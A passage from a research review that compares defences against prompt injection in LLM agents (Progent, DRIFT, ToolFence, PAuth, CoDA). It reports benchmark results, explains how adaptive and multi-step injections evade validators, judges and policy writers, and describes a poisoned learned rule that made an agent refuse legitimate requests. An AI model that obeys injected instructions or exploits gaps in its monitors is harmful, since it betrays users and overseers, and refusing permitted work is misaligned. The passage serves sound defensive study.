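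A person who approves these requests may know such things, though people tend to approve more of them as the number of requests grows. If developers use a language model that reads the same email to approve requests instead, the decision again depends on the shared input that the solver had removed.

### Does Conseca lack the guarantee?

Conseca provides monotonic confinement as Shi and colleagues define it, although the 2026 version of their paper presents it as something Conseca lacks. Conseca writes one policy before the task and never changes it, so the agent can't gain a permission during the task, with or without approval. Formally, Pᵢ = P₁ at every step, so the sets of allowed calls are always equal, and Progent counts an unchanged policy as a narrowing.

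Conseca has no safe way to add permissions when a task turns out to need them. This limits its utility, but Conseca still confines the agent as strictly as Progent does when every expansion is refused, and it also rules out poisoned narrowings.

The claim is fairer for DRIFT. Its agent can make unplanned reads without anyone's approval, and a language model can allow an unplanned write and add it to the plan. That model could count as the approver for writes, since Progent also offers automatic approval.

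### Judging a new step without the tool results

In DRIFT, a model called the Dynamic Validator judges unplanned steps. It receives the request and the two call sequences but no tool results. The text of an email therefore can't reach it directly, but can still affect its input by changing which function the agent calls next.

Li and colleagues added DRIFT's parts one at a time, with GPT-4o-mini in every role. Their rates weight the four AgentDojo workplaces equally, while Progent's rates pool all the attack pairs.

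| Configuration | Tasks solved, no attack | Tasks solved under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended agent | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| Fixed plan and validator | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
| Fixed plan, validator and injection isolator | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |

Letting a model admit new steps recovered most of the lost utility but raised attack success to about two and a half times the rate for the fixed plan. Hostile text could not directly reach the validator, so the increase must come from the steps the validator approved based on the sequence of function names, and from the unplanned reads that DRIFT allows automatically. The sequence contains little evidence, because an unplanned email looks the same to the validator whether it goes to a colleague or to a thief. The validator has reason to reject the email only if the request makes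 any email implausible.

The last row adds the injection isolator, a language model that reads each tool result and lists instructions that conflict with the user's request. Software then deletes those instructions before the agent stores the result. Because the validator doesn't read tool results, the isolator probably reduced attack success by making the agent attempt fewer harmful calls, not by making the validator stricter. However, the defence now depends again on a model that reads hostile text. Injected instructions are also harder to identify when the user has asked the agent to follow an email, because an extra line in that email doesn't clearly conflict with the request.

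Li and colleagues argue that DRIFT's validator has an easier job than Progent's updater, because it checks whether a step still serves the task, while the updater has to write new rules. Their comparison partly supports this. When they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate on AgentDojo rose from 2.2% to 9.4% for Progent and stayed below 2% for DRIFT. But DRIFT also had the isolator, and the researchers counted every question to the user as a refusal, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the validator's easier job.

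Neither CaMeL nor DRIFT did well on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks from the DRIFT group. The researchers report that most defences blocked far too much legitimate work and that CaMeL completed no tasks. They also report that DRIFT struck the best balance, though results were generally poor.

### Permissions with a source and a budget

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), from a different group than DRIFT, describes a system that also asks a separate model about missing permissions but records more in each permission it grants. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the request and a list of tools that the developers have reviewed. It then writes a set of capabilities, each of which names a tool, the kind of effect it may have, the stage of the task when the agent may use it, and the number of uses allowed.

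A capability also specifies where each sensitive argument must come from. The value may have to match one in the user's request or a trusted record, or appear in a particular field of a particular tool's result. The agent can choose arguments that carry no authority, such as the wording of a message.

Restricting where a value can come from addresses part of the poisoned narrowing described above. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a named file, the capability can require the recipient's account number to come from that file. An account number from an unrelated email then fails the check, even if the agent selects it. The rule doesn't help if the attacker wrote the file, because the fraudulent number then comes from the permitted source.

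When the agent needs a step that no capability covers, ToolFence handles it as follows:

1. The monitor, an ordinary program, blocks the call and records it as a proposal with its exact arguments.
2. A language model judge, which works separately from the agent, reviews the proposal.
3. If the judge approves, the software adds a permission for those arguments with a limited number of uses.
4. The agent proposes the call again, and the monitor checks it against the new permission, the stage of the task and the remaining budget.

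Tool results can supply a value that an existing permission calls for, but they can't create a permission. Li, Cao and Xiao express this rule as a Petri net, a formal model in which an action can occur only when the required tokens are in place. Permission tokens come only from the initial setup or an approved proposal.

They measured what these additions contribute by removing parts of the system. The agent ran on Llama-3.3-70B, and GPT-4.1-mini wrote the capabilities and judged the proposals. The attacks came from Agent Security Bench and included injected tool results and poisoned memory.

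| Configuration | Tasks solved under attack | Attack success | Judge calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 40.1% | 45.4% | 0 |
| ToolFence without new permissions | 35.8% | 4.8% | 0 |
| Full ToolFence | 44.3% | 5.1% | 0.9 |
| ToolFence without argument checks | 45.0% | 24.0% | 0.7 |
| A model judges every call | 42.0% | 7.0% | 2.8 |

In ToolFence, allowing new permissions during the task raised utility by 8.5 percentage points and attack success by only 0.3. Allowing policy changes raised attack success more in DRIFT, though the models, benchmarks and attacks all differ. ToolFence's argument checks probably explain much of its result, since attack success rose to 24.0% without them. When a permission is approved by mistake, these checks limit the damage by restricting it to the approved recipient, amount and number of uses.

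A second experiment tested how precise a permission has to be, using 285 unauthorised proposals and 227 legitimate ones. Permissions that named only a tool let through 89% of the unauthorised proposals. Permissions that also specified the source of the arguments, the stage of the task and the budget let through 1.8%. Every version accepted all the legitimate proposals. But much of the improvement comes from how the researchers built the test. They added proposals that used a permission at the wrong stage or after its budget had run out, and the stage and budget checks stopped 113 proposals each. The tool and source checks stopped 54 of the other 59.

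The remaining five came from one banking task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. The number passed the source check because it came from the user.

ToolFence did worst on AgentLAB, a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps. With Qwen3-max as the agent, 29.4% of these attacks succeeded against ToolFence, compared with 76.3% without a defence. The rates with ToolFence were 38.3% for Llama-3.3-70B and 20.1% for GPT-4.1-mini. Attackers spread their instructions over several records so that a harmful action looked like a necessary part of the work. The judge sometimes approved permissions that were too broad. It had read a proposal that seemed reasonable, from an agent that had read the records, but it hadn't read the records itself.

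This is a weaker form of shared input. The hostile text reaches the judge only through the agent's choice of call and arguments, so the attacker has fewer ways to persuade the judge. But a long attack can still exploit this channel by making each step plausible on its own. The GPT-4.1-mini agent used the same model as its policy writer and judge, yet it had the lowest rate of the three agents. This is weak evidence on whether sharing a model is harmful, because the agents also differ in how easily an attack misleads them.

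### Rules that outlast the task

ToolFence stores the general form of some permissions the judge approves, such as a payment whose recipient and amount come from the user's request, so that later sessions can reuse them without calling the judge again. The stored form contains no account numbers or other values, so an old recipient can't carry over. Reuse halved judge calls and left attack success unchanged at 5.1%. However, a form the judge approved by mistake could stay available for later tasks.

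Other defences learn whole rules from experience. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, studied one called Self-Evolving Defense (SED). After each task, a language model judges whether the agent did something harmful. If so, another prompt turns the episode into a general security rule, which SED stores and gives to the agent in later, similar tasks. The rule works by making the agent refuse, without separate software to enforce it, so the study is more relevant to how models write rules than to how software applies them.

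The researchers tried to corrupt SED directly by getting injected text copied into a rule, burying a useful rule under many others, disrupting how SED organises its rules, deceiving the judge with forged evidence, and splitting a harmful act into steps that each looked innocent. All five attacks failed in the settings they tested.

A real attack did more damage. In AgentDojo's Slack workplace, a planted instruction led an agent running on Nemotron, an open-weight model from Nvidia, to add an outsider to a private channel. SED's judge correctly called this harmful. SED should then have written a rule to ignore requests for membership changes in untrusted text, but it often wrote one that treated membership changes in general as dangerous.

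After that one episode, the agent completed 18 of 50 (36%) legitimate requests to add or invite people, compared with all 50 when it used a version of SED that hadn't learned from the episode. Each of the ten poisoned runs refused at least one legitimate request. Performance on unrelated tasks didn't drop, and the original kind of injection failed in all 60 attempts. In a second batch of ten runs, the agent completed 52% of the legitimate requests, and again no run completed them all. The effect faded somewhat as the agent handled more harmless tasks, though SED never deleted the rule.

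This dependence differs from the one in Progent's 2025 updates, where text that misled the agent could also loosen the policy. In SED, the agent's failure made the policy stricter about the same kind of action, which made both later attacks and the user's own requests less likely to succeed. Progent's solver would not stop such a rule, because it narrows the policy.

The attack works only if the agent obeys the injection. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 all resisted it, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from. The effect carried over to gpt-oss-120b, but it was weaker and less consistent. Noor and Jiang found that refusals can also arise without an attacker, because SED's judge sometimes mistook legitimate but sensitive work for an attack and SED learned rules from those mistakes.

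They tested two remedies. One gives the model a similar legitimate episode alongside the harmful one, to show what the rule should still allow. The other checks each new rule before SED stores it. Software looks for a condition that distinguishes the user's requests from those in outside text, and a model tests the rule on eight invented legitimate requests. If the rule is too broad, the model that wrote it gets up to two attempts to narrow it while still covering the original attack. Both remedies reduced the refusals but did not eliminate them, and neither let the injection through. In the ten runs with the check, 15 rules were specific enough from the start, the model corrected nine others, and one remained too broad after both attempts.

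## Are the rules too wide in the same places where the agent errs?

A policy writer that never reads hostile text may still write its loosest rules for the requests on which the agent is easiest to mislead. This could happen because the two are the same model or similar ones, or because the request leaves out information that both need.

### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the wrong answers of several hundred models on multiple-choice questions. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, which covers 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

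Choosing models from different companies reduced this overlap only a little. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on errors 2.2 percentage points more often, other things being equal. A one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement. On the Hugging Face data, a shared company added 6.6 points and a shared base architecture added 7.6. Two strong models from competing companies may therefore share more errors than their separate origins suggest.

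Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes grow more alike as models become more capable. They start from a measure that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) ÷ (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected of independent models with the same accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so c_exp is 82%. If c_obs is 91%, κ is 0.5. The researchers' own version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

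Nine models then judged other models' answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version (51% correct against 41%). A model that writes a policy makes a similar judgement in advance when it decides which actions are reasonable for a task, and it may judge an action reasonable because it would take that action itself.

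Newer models show the same overlap. Tieman and Markou (*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, 2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. They estimated how alike two models are by compressing their free-form answers together, since answers with more patterns in common compress better. Shared wrong answers, again corrected for chance, fell from 0.167 among the most alike pairs to 0.086 among the least alike, so even the least alike pairs shared more wrong answers than chance would predict. Differences in the meaning of the answers barely predicted shared errors (0.141 for the closest pairs and 0.139 for the most distant), so a developer can't infer from such differences that two models fail independently.

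Models that act as judges also make overlapping errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that, on one set of comparisons, the errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as between Google's Gemini models (0.40). Between a leading model and an open-weight one, it was only 0.07. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 within a panel of nine judges. A panel of k judges with an average correlation of ρ is worth k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes, so this panel is worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2.

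Panels usually decide by majority, though, while an enforcer blocks a call if any layer rejects it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Although a majority can outvote a single correct model, an enforcer can block a call on that model's answer alone. It also blocks legitimate work whenever any layer rejects a call by mistake.

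Some evidence suggests that combining different review methods helps catch errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a cross-model review and a review by the study's other main method together found 56.7% of the known errors in a set of code and documents, while two reviews by the other method found 42.7%. The comparison was retrospective, and the pairing was one of the better ones in the data.

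### What carries over to policy writing

No model in these experiments wrote permissions or faced an injection. Most of the experiments gave every model the same question with the same possible answers, whereas an agent and a policy writer have different instructions and produce different outputs, even when one model fills both roles. Tieman and Markou argue that comparisons of agents should cover the whole configuration, including instructions, memory and tools, but they tested models without tools or agent software.

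The figures also don't measure how often two models fail together. The 60% from Kim and colleagues is how often both models made the same mistake, counting only questions that both got wrong. But a policy writer and an agent can fail together without making the same mistake. If a careless policy writer allows payments to anyone, the rule won't stop the agent from paying an attacker's account, even if the agent's weaknesses are quite different from the writer's.

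The correlations between judges don't transfer either, because the possible range depends on how often each side fails. For two yes-or-no failures A and B with correlation ρ:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + ρ × √[P(A)(1 − P(A)) × P(B)(1 − P(B))]

If the agent issues the attacker's call in 40% of episodes and the policy permits it in 5%, attacks would succeed in 2% of episodes if the two were independent, and in about 2.7% if their correlation were 0.07. A correlation of 0.42 is impossible at these rates, because attack success can't exceed 5%, and it reaches that limit at a correlation of about 0.28.

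The studies make it plausible that capable models share habits, including habits about permissions. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose a more powerful one in over 30% of cases. If a model chooses broad tools when it acts, it may also allow them when it writes a policy, and having another company's model write the policy may not help if the habit is common. But the test measured how agents choose tools, not how they write policies, and a policy writer explicitly told to keep permissions minimal might do better.

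### A rough test with Progent

The 2026 version of Progent allows a more direct comparison, because Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the policies for several agents. These included GPT-4o itself, Claude Sonnet 4 (from another company) and Meta-SecAlign-70B (trained to resist injections). If sharing a model made joint failures more likely, GPT-4o's policies should let through a larger share of the attacks on the GPT-4o agent than of the attacks on the other two.

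| Agent (GPT-4o writes the policy) | Attack success, no defence | Attack success with Progent | Share surviving | Approximate successes, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 235 and 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% | 7% | 40 and 3 |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% | 6% | 28 and 2 |

The same-model pair did best by this measure, but the comparison is based on few successful attacks, as the counts in the last column show. Those counts are based on the assumption that the test used the 589 task-and-attack pairs left in AgentDojo's 2024 release after two travel attacks were excluded. One more successful attack would raise Claude's surviving share to 10%, and one fewer would lower it to 5%.

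The three agents also failed on different attacks. GPT-4o obeyed many injections, including some unrelated to the user's task that almost any policy would block. An agent that resists those may fail mainly when the injected instruction looks like part of the task, and a policy is more likely to permit the resulting call, whichever model wrote the policy. A more careful agent could therefore have a higher surviving share simply because its few failures are on attacks that are harder for a policy to block.

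Progent's updates were on in these runs, so GPT-4o also read the hostile tool results. The table therefore combines the effect of a shared model with the effect of shared input. The surviving share is also approximate, because Progent's error messages may lead an agent to give up or try something else.

Shi and colleagues also kept GPT-4o as the agent and varied the model that wrote the policies. Attack success stayed below 5% with every model and was 1% with the best, so no unrelated policy writer clearly did better than GPT-4o. These runs had the same updates enabled.

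The 2025 runs with fixed policies are a cleaner test, because no tool results reached the policy writer. Policies from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an unrelated model, let through slightly more attacks on the GPT-4o agent than GPT-4o's own policies did, and both let through more than those of Llama-3.3-70B or Qwen2.5-72B. The agent also completed more of its tasks under the policies from GPT-4o and Claude. The simplest explanation is therefore that these two models wrote somewhat looser rules, which helped both the user and the attacker, rather than that sharing a model does harm.

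A proper test would pair each of several agents with each of several policy writers and check whether each fixed policy allows the attacker's call. It would show whether a model writes unusually loose policies for the requests where it also fails as an agent, after adjusting for how permissive its policies are in general and how hard each request is for all the models. Neither version of the Progent study reports data in this form.

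### When the request leaves out the recipient

Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a particular file. An isolated policy writer can infer that the task needs one tool to read the file and another to send money, but not who should receive the money, because the account number is in the file. It can either forbid the payment, which makes the task fail, or allow a payment to any account.

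If the policy allows payments to any account, the agent chooses the recipient after reading a file that an attacker may have altered. The policy then permits a redirected payment every time, so P(B) is 1 and the attack succeeds exactly as often as the agent picks the wrong account. The enforcer will still stop the agent from changing the user's password or emailing the bank statements, but it won't check the recipient, which is the argument that matters most for this task.

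The agent is also more likely to err on this request. If a planted message asks for a password change during a bill payment, a well-trained model can notice that the user didn't want one. A false account number on the bill is harder to notice, because the user told the agent to take the number from the bill. Leaving the account number out of the request therefore widens the rule and makes the agent easier to mislead, and it would do so even if the two models had nothing in common.

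Surapani and colleagues describe an authorisation decision as combining two records, one of who delegated authority to whom and one of where each piece of content came from. These records conflict in an ordinary injection, such as when the user authorises a summary and a stranger emails a request for a transfer. In the bill example, the user has in effect authorised payment to whatever destination the file gives, so the record of delegation supports the payment. Only knowledge of who wrote or last changed the file would give a reason to refuse.

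Progent's results fit the view that many rules are loose because the policy writer lacked information, more than because it drafted them carelessly. When the first policies stayed fixed, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. The rate fell below 1.0% when Shi and colleagues let the policy writer, GPT-4o, tighten its rules during the task but refused every expansion. So more than half of the attacks that the first policies let through failed once GPT-4o could fill in details from tool results. However, AgentDojo's standard injections don't try to influence how a policy tightens, so the gain might be smaller against an attacker who does.

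In the runs with manual approval, where no attack succeeded, the researchers had a person review the first policy and each expansion. They assumed this person would never grant the money-sending tool without restricting the recipient. That assumption favours security in the bill example, at least until someone supplies the account number. The researchers also say Progent may grant more than the minimum permissions when a user's initial request is ambiguous.

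### How PAuth handles missing details

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PAuth, a system that sends such cases to the user instead of writing a broad rule. Websites usually give other software access through OAuth, a standard in which one permission covers a whole function, such as making transfers. PAuth tries to authorise only the exact calls that a request implies. A $500 spending limit would be too loose for this, because an agent told to pay $100 could pay $499.

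Each website's server has its own language model, which translates the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Without running the program, ordinary code uses it to work out which call the server should expect, how to calculate each argument, and which conditions must hold before the call.

In one of the researchers' examples, the user asks the agent to check the balance on a Citi credit card and, if it is over $1,000, to pay a quarter of it from a Chase account. The check works as follows:

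1. Chase's server derives a rule that expects one transfer to Citi, for a quarter of the balance, if the balance is over $1,000.
2. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 with a digital signature that ties the number to that lookup.
3. The agent proposes a transfer and passes on Citi's signed result.
4. Chase verifies the signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, and calculates 1,200 ÷ 4 = 300.
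5. It allows a transfer of exactly $300 to the Citi account. For $301 or a different recipient, it asks the user.

A PAuth rule can depend on a number that nobody knew when the model wrote the rule, if a program can calculate it from structured data. If finding the value would require a language model, as with an account number somewhere in a document, PAuth uses a placeholder that matches nothing, and the call goes to the user. In the same situation, a policy writer in Progent can allow any recipient. The rule format therefore helps determine whether an ambiguous request leads to an excessive permission or an extra question.

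Sharma and colleagues measured both kinds of error on 100 tasks, 95 of them from AgentDojo. With GPT-4.1 as the translator, PAuth authorised 71 of the tasks in their original wording. In the other 29, the request left values vague or referred to them without stating them, so PAuth asked the user. After the researchers added the missing details, PAuth authorised all 100. They also tried 634 calls that departed from the tasks by changing an amount or recipient, using an unrelated tool or skipping a condition. PAuth let none of them through without asking, with either the original or the revised wording.

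The missing details vary a good deal in how much they matter for security:

| Area | Original request | What the researchers added |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | Check and update next month's rent payment | The new amount |
| Slack | Invite a new colleague and add her to "the necessary channels", with details in a message | Her name and address, and the two channels |
| Calendar | Say how much time is left to get to lunch with Sarah | That the time runs from the end of an earlier meeting |
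| Travel | Add a reminder for a certain day to book a table | The start and end of the reminder |

An agent that picks the wrong hour for a reminder does little harm, but one that takes the new colleague's address from a message an attacker has altered may invite the attacker into the company's Slack. The researchers don't say how many of the 29 tasks carry each kind of risk, so 29% is an upper limit on the share where an attacker could exploit the gap, at least on this benchmark. AgentDojo's designers wanted openings for injections, so ordinary requests may be vague more or less often than the benchmark's.

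### What the PAuth test leaves out

The 634 calls are close to a direct measurement of P(B), because the researchers submitted them to the enforcer without waiting for an agent to make a mistake. But PAuth's rules require exact values, so a call with a changed amount would pass only if the model had mistranslated the request in a way that allowed that amount. The result mostly shows that translation errors were rare or harmless on these tasks. Two of the researchers checked the rules for all 100 tasks by hand and found them correct. Three other models also made no errors on the subsets they were given. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks suit the system, since most are clear and self-contained.

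The paper treats ambiguity as a separate problem, and most of it assumes that the request has only one meaning. In its design, an agent can avoid the extra question by reading the file first, writing the value it found into the request, highlighting that value, and asking the user to confirm and sign the new version. For the bill, the agent would propose a request that names the account.

If an attacker has altered the file, the highlighted account is the attacker's. Once the user signs, every server will derive a rule that correctly matches the request but permits a payment to the attacker. The policy writer never reads the altered file, but the request it works from contains a value from that file. Only the user can still catch the error, by comparing the account number with something the attacker couldn't change, such as an earlier bill. Sharma and colleagues list the user's careful review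 of every request among PAuth's trust assumptions.

Even a rule that a program can calculate may depend on data that outsiders influence. One banking task asks the agent to refund the 10.00 that the user has just received from a friend. PAuth's rule searches recent transactions for an incoming payment of 10.00 and allows a refund only to its sender. If a stranger also sends the user 10.00, the search may pick the stranger's payment. The bank's signature proves that the transaction is real but not that the sender is the friend. Here the stranger would only get their own money back, but a similar rule could matter more if the sender it picked received something more valuable.

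Even a fairly loose model-written policy can improve on the permissions people grant. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's finding that identities in cloud systems used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub had more privileges than they needed. They also describe an agent asked to summarize the open issues in one code repository. The task needs two read-only tools, but a common type of access token gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. A policy that allowed ten unnecessary tools would still remove most of that excess.

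### Harm within permitted actions

Some attacks succeed under any policy that lets the user's task go ahead. If a user asks for a hotel in Paris and leaves the choice to the agent, text planted by an attacker can steer the agent towards a particular one. The user authorised the agent to make such a booking, so no rule about tool calls can block it without also blocking legitimate bookings. A better policy writer, or one less closely related to the agent, wouldn't help.

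How much a rule can check depends partly on how the user words the request. One of the PAuth tasks asks for the cheapest item under $80. The rule finds that item in the shop's signed product list and allows payment only for the resulting cart total. If planted text leads the agent to buy a different product, the total will normally differ and the payment will fail the check. If the user asks for "a good pair of shoes", a program can't calculate which pair qualifies, so the choice stays with the agent.

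False text is even harder to exclude. A misled agent may wrongly tell the user that a contract has no penalty clause, and the enforcer doesn't check this answer because it is not a tool call. If the agent emails the claim to someone else, the enforcer can check the recipient but not whether the text is accurate. PAuth's placeholder for values that a language model produces can send such an email to the user for approval, but the user would have to read the contract to notice the error.

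Shi and colleagues treat both false text and the steering of choices as outside Progent's scope. They dropped the two hotel-steering attacks from their 2026 tests, arguing that an attacker who controls the source of the information could falsify it without any injection, and that even a person couldn't tell it was false. That argument holds for an attacker who runs the hotel's listing, but less well for one who can only post a review, because an injection in the review may influence the agent far more than an honest or dishonest opinion would.

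Without the successful travel attacks and the 40 pairs that involve the two hotel attacks, the 2025 counts fall to 15 of 589 (2.5%) under fixed policies and 6 of 589 (1.0%) with updates, the same rates as in the 2026 version. The match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that all the successful travel attacks had steered the agent to another hotel. If so, more than half of the attacks that got past the updated policies in 2025 could not have been stopped by any rule about tool calls.

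## Does the protection survive attackers who know about it?

Most of the attack success rates above come from fixed lists of attacks written before the policy existed, so they measure how often the agent and its policy fail together on those attacks. An attacker who knows about the defence can choose goals and injection wording to get around it. The attacker can look for a harmful call that the policy already permits, or for text that makes the agent propose a call and also makes the policy writer allow it. A fixed list would include such an attack only by luck, so a low success rate on it is weak evidence that the two layers fail independently.

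Two of the monitors that Aljumaily and colleagues built performed almost equally against fixed attacks but very differently against a simulated attacker who adapts. Both check the arguments of each call, but only the hardened monitor has safeguards against disguised values, such as an address written in an unusual form. With real models and fixed attacks, the simple monitor let 10% of attacks on the smaller model and 21% on the larger one succeed, compared with 9% and 22% for the hardened monitor. The simulated attacker remembers which forms the monitor has blocked and tries others. With up to 25 attempts, it got past the simple monitor in 85% of campaigns and the hardened one in 31%. The simulated agent follows assumed rules, but the monitors are real code. Tested without any agent, the simple monitor accepted 18 of 33 working attack variants and the hardened one accepted 6.

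### Twelve defences that fell to adaptive attacks

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) give a broader warning about fixed lists in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules). The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the twelve, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

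The attacks were adaptive: the researchers tuned each one to the defence it targeted. They proposed candidate attacks, scored the results, and revised the best. Depending on the defence, they used gradients, reinforcement learning or an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote promising attacks. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

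On AgentDojo, the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that rearrange or mark up the prompt, but the adaptive search succeeded over 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive search. Adaptive attacks also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four detectors that screen incoming text, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard.

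The detectors are the closest parallel to an agent with a separate policy writer, because an attack has to evade the detector and also get the agent to follow it. Nasr and colleagues found text that did both, even when they combined several detectors. Multiplying the layers' separate failure rates on fixed attacks would have given a risk estimate that was far too low.

None of the twelve defences enforces a policy for each task in code. They all depend on how a model interprets hostile text, so an attacker can defeat them with better wording. That can't change a policy that a model finished before any hostile text arrived. The precedent therefore applies fully to the agent, and to any model that reads tool results to update or approve rules, but not to the enforcer or to an isolated policy.

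That still matters for the published Progent results, because MetaSecAlign was one of the agents tested. Fixed attacks rarely succeeded against it even without a defence. If an adaptive attack can make it obey the attacker 96% of the time, almost all the protection has to come from the policy, which the fixed attacks hardly tested on its own.

*AutoDojo* tested both kinds of defence against an adaptive attacker. The attacker uses a language model that reads a ranked list of earlier injections, guesses why they failed and writes a new one. Its only feedback is how often each injection succeeded. On a GPT-4o-mini agent, five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero. The adaptive attacker regained some success against all of them except Progent. It reached 28.0% against PIGuard, which had blocked every fixed attack.

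This result favours rules enforced in code, but the attacker could change only the injection's wording. The benchmark supplied each goal, and the attacker could not swap it for one the policy would permit. The attacker also didn't know the user's request and had to write a single injection that worked across several requests.

### An independent test of Progent

In June 2026, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues tested Progent with an attack aimed at its policy updates, in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They did not help build Progent, though their company develops agent-security tools on the same principle. They began from the premise that repeated attempts make attacks more likely to succeed, even against recent models. They cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent under adaptive attack, where the success rate rose from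 4.7% after one attempt to 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred.

The test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, as both the agent and the policy writer. Policy updates were on, including ones that widened permissions, so the same model read the same hostile tool results in both roles. The researchers took the first eight user tasks from three AgentDojo workplaces, paired each task with every attacker goal and repeated the whole study three times. They left out the travel tasks because the agent got stuck in very long loops.

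Their adaptive attack was a single handwritten template. It presented the harmful action as a routine step that somebody had already authorised, in the hope that the policy writer would add the necessary permission.

| Attack success (mean of three runs) | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
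| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut average attack success to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues think that presenting the action as routine made the injection less forceful, so the agent obeyed it less often. If so, the adaptive attack lost more because the agent obeyed less often than it gained, if anything, by misleading the policy writer. They concede that their low figure "may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defense".

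The average also hides opposite changes in Slack and banking. The published rates imply that, over the three runs, successful attacks on Slack fell from 13 with the standard wording to 5 with the adaptive wording, while those in banking rose from 4 to 8. The researchers describe the rise in banking as within one standard deviation, but at 1.8 points it exceeds both standard deviations they report (0.7 and 1.3). The four extra successes could still be due to chance. If the researchers had counted the agent's proposals and the enforcer's decisions separately, they could have checked whether the adaptive text loosened the banking policies while making the agent less obedient.

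The three runs agreed closely, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points for Progent under the standard attack. But they used the same tasks and attack text, with the agent's randomness turned off, so this agreement is weak evidence of how Progent would do on other tasks or against other attacks. The Workspace results can't be used to judge the defence, because the undefended agent ignored every injection there.

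In theory, the policy writer and the agent could easily fail together here, since the same weak model fills both roles and reads the same text. In the 2025 Progent tests, weaker policy writers did much worse once they could read tool results. Qwen2.5-7B may have avoided this partly by writing very restrictive policies. The share of user tasks completed under the standard attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and on Slack from 47.5% to 20.8%. The defended agent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

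The researchers acknowledge the other limits. They tested one defence on one weak agent with a small sample of tasks, and nobody has peer-reviewed the study. They didn't optimise the attack or try attacks that use only the tools a policy already allows. They say they will test that last kind of attack next.

### Policies from models compared with reference policies

In *Only What You've Signed Up For*, Cardei, Pinto and colleagues ran a stronger attack in October 2026 and measured how much security depends on who makes the policy. Their system, CoDA, protects agents that run on diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over many steps rather than writing from left to right as most language models do. As the model refines a tool call, CoDA enforces the policy by ruling out forbidden tool names and argument values.

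In CoDA, the model that makes the policy chooses which tools the agent may use and which predefined kinds of check apply. Ordinary code then works out the permitted values, such as a recipient named in the request, so the model doesn't write the detailed conditions. The model reads the user's request, the tool descriptions and the check definitions, but never a tool result, and the policy stays fixed during the task.

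The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 write policies, and compared these with reference policies. Each reference policy began as a model's draft, which people checked and revised over several rounds. The agent, the enforcement and the attack method were the same for both kinds of policy, so any difference in attack success comes mainly from the policies.

The attacker works on one pair of user task and harmful goal at a time. A program keeps a small population of injections and runs the defended agent on each one. A language model reads the record of each run and explains why the attack failed, and the program uses this feedback to revise the most promising injections. The search stops when an attack succeeds, or after six generations or 100 different injections. The attacker can see what the agent does but not the policy.

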